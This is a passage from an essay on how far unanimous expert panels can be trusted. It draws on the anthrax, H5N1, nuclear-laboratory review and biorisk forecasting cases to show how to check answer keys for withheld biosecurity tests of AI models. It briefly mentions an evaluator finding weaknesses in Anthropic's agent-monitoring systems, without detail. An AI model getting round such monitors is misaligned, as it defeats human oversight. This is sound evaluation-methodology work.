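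Repeated tests did not always agree. GAO identified 14 duplicate samples in the collection, and only three gave consistent results on all five tests (two of the tests looked for the same mutation). In one case, a sample tested positive on all five and another from the same stock tested negative on all five, so a negative result could come from a stock that contained the mutations.

GAO also checked whether the mutations appeared in laboratories with no connection to the one that held RMR-1029, using records of past shipments to sort the samples.

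| Mutation | Samples from laboratories with a direct link | Samples from laboratories with no link |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 32 of 739 (4.3%) | 0 of 119 |
| A3 | 20 of 739 (2.7%) | 0 of 119 |
| D | 49 of 739 (6.6%) | 8 of 119 (6.7%) |
| E | 22 of 739 (3.0%) | 0 of 119 |

Mutation D was just as common in laboratories with no link to RMR-1029, so finding it in a sample is poor evidence of descent from that stock. The other three mutations were better evidence. If 3% of unconnected samples carried mutation E, the chance of finding none in 119 would be about 2.7%. This assumes that the samples were independent, but the 119 came from only seven laboratories, which may have grown many of them from the same stocks.

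Similarly, the figure of eight matches in 1,059 samples can't be read as a probability of less than 1%. Anthrax reproduces by copying itself, and laboratories make copies of copies, so different samples may share an origin. If the FBI is right that all eight matching samples came from one flask, it counted one match eight times. GAO and the National Research Council both objected to statistics that treated the samples as independent.

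Neither objection required experience growing anthrax. GAO had a committee of the American Statistical Association review its plans and draft, according to Amstat News' *GAO to FBI*. A team working on an ordinary biology test could likewise ask a statistician for help without finding another virologist.

The genetic evidence still points towards RMR-1029, though less firmly than the Department of Justice claimed, and it cannot identify a person. The Department counted as many as 377 people with access to the secure areas of two USAMRIID buildings after Ivins created the flask in 1997, though it may have counted some of them twice. The case linking Ivins to the flask's use in the attacks depends on the hours, emails and other evidence that neither outside review assessed.

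### Two papers about bird flu

In 2011 two teams made the bird flu virus H5N1 transmissible between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October, according to a press statement by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012). The board is an independent committee that advises the US government on research that could do both good and harm.

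Late that year the board recommended that the journals publish the papers only in abbreviated form, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). A World Health Organization meeting, which Tiki-Toki's online timeline *H5N1* dates to 16 and 17 February 2012, favoured full publication. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. By early April the board and the World Health Organization agreed, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*.

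The agreement did not last long. On 12 April Michael Osterholm, a board member, sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He wrote that the agenda and speakers for the closed March meeting, which an NIH office had chosen, were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, an article from CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre he headed at the University of Minnesota.

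Patterson replied on 25 April and denied that anyone had planned the agenda to achieve a particular result, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Responds To Criticism Over Handling Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies* (2012). She also wrote that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). His failure to object earlier weakens his complaint about procedure, but it doesn't show that the speakers were balanced.

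### New manuscripts and new speakers

The NSABB (2012) had already explained its reversal in a statement after the March meeting, writing that additional information had changed its calculation of risks and benefits. To the board, the revised manuscripts did not seem to contain anything that would let someone misuse the research immediately. It also cited a new government policy on overseeing such research and new evidence that knowing particular mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

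These are good reasons to reconsider, and a board should be willing to change its advice after seeing a revised paper. But the board heard the new information and the speakers at the same meeting, so nobody can tell from the result which of them changed members' minds. Some of the new information also came from the researchers themselves, who knew the experiments better than anyone but wanted to publish.

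The votes only partly support Osterholm's complaint. The same members at the same meeting treated the two papers differently, which suggests that they considered the contents. Even Osterholm voted with the majority on Kawaoka's paper. The vote on Fouchier's paper was 12 to 6, close enough that the choice of speakers could have mattered. If the speakers won over three members of the majority, a balanced programme would have produced a 9–9 tie, and if they won over four, the motion would have failed 8 to 10.

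The NIH could have made this easier to judge by having members read the revised manuscripts and record a provisional vote before hearing any speakers. A large shift between that vote and the final one would have shown that the presentations had an effect, though not whether they had misled anyone. The NIH could also have let Osterholm and the officials each choose half of the speakers.

### Facts, values and answer keys

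The source of the anthrax spores is a question of fact, with one right answer even if nobody ever finds enough evidence to prove it. The bird flu decision also depended partly on questions of fact, such as how deadly H5N1 was to people, which experts disagreed about. In February 2012, according to Tiki-Toki, the virologist Peter Palese argued that the World Health Organization had greatly overestimated the fatality rate. Better data could in principle settle that dispute.

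Better data could not settle the whole decision, because board members can agree on the facts and still vote differently. Suppose two members agree that publishing a paper would save 20 lives a year through better surveillance, but would also create a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of an attack that kills a million people, or ten expected deaths a year. One votes to publish because the paper would save more lives than it would be expected to take. The other votes against because they think a government should accept almost no risk of contributing to a mass killing.

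Later events might not show who was right either. If the yearly risk of an attack were one in 100,000, ten years without one would be almost certain. If the risk were one in 100, a thousand times higher, the probability would still be about 90%. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether the board had taken an acceptable risk.

On a question like this, the choice of panel members can decide the result even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose that 80% of influenza researchers and 30% of biosecurity specialists would favour publication. A panel of 12 influenza researchers and six biosecurity specialists would on average vote about 11 to 7 in favour. With the numbers reversed, it would vote about 10 to 8 against. Both groups have a stake, since influenza researchers benefit from open publication and biosecurity specialists have built careers on taking such threats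 seriously. If a panel drawn from only one group were unanimous, that might show only that its members have the same priorities.

An answer key should contain facts. Whether the cloudy yeast sample made the meter read too low does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk, and an experiment can show that every reviewer was wrong. But the wording of some questions calls for a value judgement. If the yeast question asked what the student should do next, one expert might recommend repeating the whole dilution series for accuracy, while another might accept the diluted reading to save an afternoon. The question would have one correct answer only if it specified how much accuracy the student needs.

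Decisions about which items to withhold, or which requests a model should refuse, are closer to the bird flu case. When SecureBio's reviewers all approve a prompt for the highest risk class in BioTIER, they are judging both what the information could do and how much risk is acceptable. A tester should ask reviewers separately whether an answer is correct and whether the item is safe to share. Otherwise, when a reviewer rejects an item as too dangerous, the tester may think the answer is wrong.

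## What the cases share, and how a small panel can be tested

The table lists eight verdicts on which trusted experts agreed. The last column gives the time from the verdict to the evidence that did most to confirm or overturn it.

| Verdict | Who agreed | What they had in common | What settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in Humanity's Last Exam are right | Up to three reviewers per question, then the organisers | A review of a few minutes, with no duty to check the answer | Literature searches and new experts overturned many | About six months |
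| The Iraqi trailers made germ weapons | A military team and CIA analysts | Curveball's description | Engineers overturned it | 11 days in secret, 16 months in public |
| The trailers could not make germ weapons as built | Nine civilian scientists and engineers | An inspection of both trailers | The Iraq Survey Group confirmed it | 16 months |
| Yellow rain was a toxin weapon | Two university laboratories and American officials | Samples and accounts from refugees | Microscopes, other laboratories and wild bees largely overturned it | Two and a half years |
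| Tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak | Soviet officials and doctors | One official account | Autopsies, a map and wind records overturned it | About 15 years |
| A military plant caused the outbreak | American intelligence agencies | Classified information | The same evidence confirmed it | About 15 years |
| The Ames strain of anthrax was common | At least four anthrax specialists | A belief current in their field | Shipping and stock records overturned it | One expert still believed it after six years |
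| The revised bird flu papers should appear | Most of an advisory board | One closed meeting with one set of speakers | Nothing, since it was partly a question of values | Open |

Later evidence overturned five of these verdicts, at least in part, and confirmed two. The people who did most to settle the cases usually used a different method from the first group's, such as working out what a tank could physically do or plotting where patients had spent their days.

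The mistakes had very different causes. Curveball lied, the anthrax specialists were honestly wrong, and many of the exam's reviewers had never checked the answers they approved. More time would have helped the exam's reviewers, but not an analyst who trusted Curveball. Access also affected how long the corrections took. Anyone could read the exam, while Meselson's team had to wait 13 years to enter Sverdlovsk.

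Such a list can't show how often unanimous experts are wrong, because their shared mistakes attract inquiries and books, while their correct verdicts seldom do. Suppose 1,000 panels reach a unanimous verdict and 950 of them are right. If historians write about 40 of the 50 failures and 10 of the successes, four-fifths of the famous cases will be failures, although only one panel in 20 failed. A tester who wants to know how good her own reviewers are has to measure them, and she can do much of this without publishing any questions.

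### Hiding the answer key

The easiest measure is to have each reviewer write down an answer before seeing the key. This catches slips and misconceptions that only the author holds, which a reviewer might otherwise accept after reading a confident explanation. It doesn't catch mistakes the reviewer would make unaided, such as blaming the pipette.

A tester can measure how much seeing the answer key influences reviewers by hiding it, for a random half of the items, until they have answered. Suppose they reject 4% of the keys they see from the start and 12% of the keys they see only after answering. If the rejections are correct and both halves have the same share of wrong keys, seeing the key early makes reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors they would otherwise catch.

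The drawback of blind answering is the time it takes. If a bench question takes an hour to answer properly, three reviewers need a combined 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to answer a 200-question test. With a pool of perhaps 20 suitable people, a tester may have to collect blind answers for only a sample of the questions.

### Planting wrong keys

Blind answers still don't show how many faults the reviewers miss. The tester can measure this by taking items whose answers are well established, replacing their keys with wrong ones, and mixing the items into the test. She tells the reviewers that some keys are deliberately wrong but not which ones. Software engineers do the same with programs and call it error seeding.

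Suppose she plants 40 wrong keys and the panel flags 30, a catch rate of 75%. If the panel also flags 15 genuine faults, and catches genuine faults at the same rate, the test had about 15 / 0.75 = 20 genuine faults, and about five remain. She needs a fair number of plants for this estimate to be reliable, because a panel that misses 14% of wrong keys will still catch all of 20 planted ones about one time in 20.

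The weak point is the assumption that planted faults are as easy to spot as genuine ones. In the earlier worked example, 40% of the 150 wrong keys fooled every reviewer, and each reviewer missed 30% of the rest. A tester who planted only ordinary slips would find that each reviewer missed 30% of them, and would expect a panel of three to miss about four of the 150 wrong keys. The panel would actually miss about 62.

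Real mistakes that got past an earlier panel make better planted errors. The wrong answer about opened ampoules in Humanity's Last Exam would be a good one for a panel of pharmacists. A developer could also keep a file of errors it has removed from its own tests. Planting these errors catches known blind spots, but it can't catch a misconception that everyone in the field still believes, because no one would know to plant it.

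Reviewers who know about the planted keys may read more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate applies only to tests in which reviewers expect them. The tester also has to remove every planted key before giving the test to any model.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between the faults they find can give a rough estimate of how many remain, without anyone planting faults in advance. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

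Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all faults, her 10 are two-thirds of the total, so the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different faults, which leaves one that neither noticed.

This assumes that the two find faults independently, which reviewers with the same training may not do. Suppose the test has 30 faults. Fifteen are easy, and the reviewers find 12 and 10 of these, with eight in common, as in the first example. The other 15 come from a misconception that both reviewers hold, so neither finds any. The estimate is still 15, but 16 faults remain unfound instead of one.

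The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let *N* be the true number of faults, *p* and *q* the shares that the two reviewers find, and *c* the covariance of their finds, which is the amount by which the share they both find exceeds *p* × *q*. On average the lists have *Np* and *Nq* entries with *N*(*pq* + *c*) in common, so the estimate comes to roughly

*N* × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*).

The estimate is right when *c* is zero and too low when *c* is positive. In the example with 30 faults, *p* is 0.4, *q* is one-third and *c* is 0.133, which equals *pq*. The estimate is therefore half the true number.

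Reviewers who look for different things produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If a virologist finds 12 biological faults and a statistician finds 10 design faults, with only two in common, the formula gives 60, which may be far too many. Small counts also make the estimate unstable. With six shared faults instead of eight, it rises from 15 to 20. The reviewers also have to agree afterwards on which of their objections were sound, because a false alarm on both lists would otherwise count as a shared fault. For two virologists from similar laboratories, the tester should treat the estimate as an approximate minimum.

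### Reviewers from other places and other fields

To lower *c*, a tester can look for reviewers who trained in other countries, disciplines or laboratories. A reviewer who trained elsewhere can catch a misconception that one supervisor passed on to a generation of students, or a habit from one country's manuals. She is less likely to catch a mistake caused by the difficulty of the problem itself, like some of those in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and she won't catch an error in a textbook that everyone uses.

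How the tester finds reviewers can also affect how independent they are. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* drew its panel from Germany, Austria and Switzerland and asked participants to refer others, partly to get a wide range of views. But people tend to recommend those they know and respect, so a panel can grow by referral without gaining much independence. Governments may find experts in the same way. According to the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited and ad hoc relationships with science advisers.

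### How the nuclear weapons laboratories review one another

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in tests in 1992. Like reviewers of a dangerous virology item, its weapons designers must now approve answers they can't check by the obvious experiment, and only people with clearances may help. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how the designers manage.

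Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear parts. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 weapons reviews a year. Roughly half are internal, and the other half include people from another laboratory or from outside the weapons complex. A 2003 law also requires red teams, with members from all three laboratories, to challenge the design team's assumptions in the yearly assessment of each weapon.

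Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and physical models, including different equations for the behaviour of plutonium. Both tend to trust a result when their simulations agree despite these differences, and the teams work out why when they don't. Since 2008 each director has also had a team at the rival laboratory assess his weapons with its own models and report directly to him. No funding depends on the findings, and some directors say the scheme has worked because it has no winner or loser. By contrast, in a design contest called the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the competing teams criticised each other's designs in a large meeting that included government officials, and the resentment had still not faded by 2015.

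Some of the best contributions came from people who were not weapons specialists. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error in a safety signal for a weapon's arming and firing system. Sandia's staff had missed the error despite in-house reviews, and the US Air Force made changes after it was found. Someone else, who knew nuclear fuel but not weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

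The National Academies committee judged the reviews "healthy and robust", but not a substitute for weapons tests. The laboratories themselves supplied these examples of successful review, and no one can list the errors that all of their reviewers missed. But the committee thought that nuclear explosions would have revealed few, if any, of the faults that reviewers found. A test shows whether a weapon works that day, but often not why, so review is useful even when experiments are possible.

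The committee also heard that the laboratories' independence was at risk. Staff and managers often moved between them, and the government encouraged the laboratories to share codes and methods. Sharing saves money, but if both laboratories run the same code, their agreement no longer shows that the code is right. Los Alamos and Livermore also had little written guidance on when a review was needed and who should take part. The number of staff with hands-on nuclear test experience was shrinking, and the committee expected it to reach zero in a decade or so.

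A biosecurity tester can't copy most of this, since she has no second laboratory of virologists. But if two organisations check each other's items, she could ask one to work from the literature and the other from bench experience. The results would go only to the item writers, who would have less reason to be defensive. A single outsider from a neighbouring field would cost even less and, like the British reviewer, might find a fault that can be spotted without any knowledge of the virus.

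### Bringing the outsider to the questions

An outside reviewer needs somewhere to read secret items. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies let independent evaluators work on their premises with employee-like access. The paper is about how companies use and control their own AI systems, but the arrangement would also suit a withheld biology test.

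The company could vet the evaluators, supervise them, limit what they take off site, and require a cooling-off period in their contracts. In return, the evaluators would keep control of a published report. The company could remove only sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the missing parts affected their conclusions. With a biology test, the public could learn, for example, that outsiders had rejected nine of 100 answer keys without learning anything about those nine.

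In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks probing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Small visits like this can be productive, but they don't increase the number of virologists, and export law still applies to a Canadian working in a California office. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluation on a company's terms will come to serve the company. They report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun to threaten the independence of the new arrangements.

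### Fifty-nine experts on one threat

A wider group may not agree at all. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, read one another's answers, and may then change their own. The answers are anonymous, which removes some of the pressure to follow a senior colleague.

The participants included current and former American officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds ranging from biology and medicine to national security. They estimated the chance of a biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years. According to an Ars Technica report reproduced in the blog post *Risk* (2015), 59 people gave answers from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. Those with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers were more likely than younger participants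 to give higher ones.

A small panel drawn from these 59 could easily have seemed to agree. If half of them thought an attack more likely than not and half thought the opposite, three people picked at random would all be on the same side about a quarter of the time. This would probably happen more often if the three were all biologists or had recommended one another. A government that consulted only three people who agreed would not learn how divided the field was.

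As with the bird flu papers, a decade without incident is weak evidence about who was right. If no such attack occurred in those ten years, as seems to be the case, the people who answered 100% were wrong, but the result favours an answer of 1% over one of 57.5% by only 2.3 to one (0.99 / 0.425). It is easier in principle to establish whether an answer key is correct, and experts may well agree more about yeast biology than about terrorism. The study shows how much disagreement the choice of participants can hide, but it doesn't suggest that virologists disagree this much about laboratory technique.

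### Scoring experts on known answers

When experts disagree, a tester has to decide whose judgement counts for more. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that bases this decision on a short examination instead of reputation. The experts first estimate quantities that the organiser knows and they don't. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate, a low figure they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

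Cooke scores each expert on calibration and on how informative their ranges are. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine out of ten of their ranges should contain the truth. An expert for whom only four out of ten do is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. The second score is needed because anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and can drop experts whose calibration is too poor.

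The evidence for the method is decent but disputed. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies and found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one. That comparison favored performance weighting because it used the same questions to set the weights and judge the results. When they held some questions back, the performance-weighted estimates were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative, and they still scored higher on Cooke's combined measure. In 2008 the decision theorist Robert Clemen had held back one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weighting. Cooke objected that this procedure was biased against his method. A tester who cares more about avoiding false confidence than about narrow ranges has less reason to prefer the performance-weighted estimates.

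Surveys about biological catastrophe may lack any such check. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford and note that nobody had calibrated the participants beforehand. The median participant put the chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 2%, or roughly one in 4,600 a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own three rough calculations, covering risky research, terrorism and war, add up to at most about one in 370,000 a year, some 80 times lower. They describe these calculations as conservative and say they left out future technology, so the gap doesn't prove the participants wrong.

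Choosing people by their record can change the answer as much as changing the method. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in biological risk put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, put it at 0.01%. Nobody knows which group is nearer the truth, and a good record of forecasting elections and prices may be poor evidence of skill in judging pathogens.

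For a biology test, scoring would catch overconfidence, even if the whole panel shared it. It would catch a shared misconception only if one of the known answers happened to contradict it. Otherwise, an expert who holds the misconception but scores well on everything else can still get a large weight. The method is also designed for quantities, such as how many cells survive a treatment. A tester could adapt it to answer keys that are simply right or wrong by asking reviewers how sure they are, then checking whether answers they call 90% certain are right 90% of the time. The tester would need known answers about the same kind of work, and these are scarcest for viruses that few people have handled.

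### Trying it on something harmless

A laboratory result can reveal a mistake that every reviewer shares. For many questions about a dangerous virus, the tester can run the disputed step on a harmless relative, or on cells with no virus in them. The technicians don't need to see the question. Sandia similarly flies warheads with a mock nuclear explosive inside, so its engineers can test almost everything except the explosion.

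The experiment cannot test anything specific to the dangerous organism. Two related viruses may behave the same way in a freezer but differently in a cell culture, so someone has to judge whether the substitute is close enough. Experts from the same small pool make that judgement, so a mistake they share can re-enter the test through the choice of substitute. Some procedures are also too sensitive to practise even on a harmless relative, because the danger lies in the technique.

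Experiments on a random sample of the approved keys can expose errors that all the reviewers share. Experiments are expensive, but a tester who runs them only where reviewers disagree will never find those errors. In the earlier example, ten reviewers with shared errors approved about 910 keys, of which 60 were wrong. Experiments on 45 approved keys, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one error that all ten reviewers had missed.

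A surprising result also needs checking, because the technician may have made a mistake, and a reviewer whose answer it contradicts is likely to blame one. The laboratory should therefore include a control whose outcome nobody disputes. For the yeast question, this could be a series of dilute samples, in which halving the number of cells should halve the reading. If it does, and the meter still reads too low on the cloudy flask, a pipetting error is a much less likely explanation.
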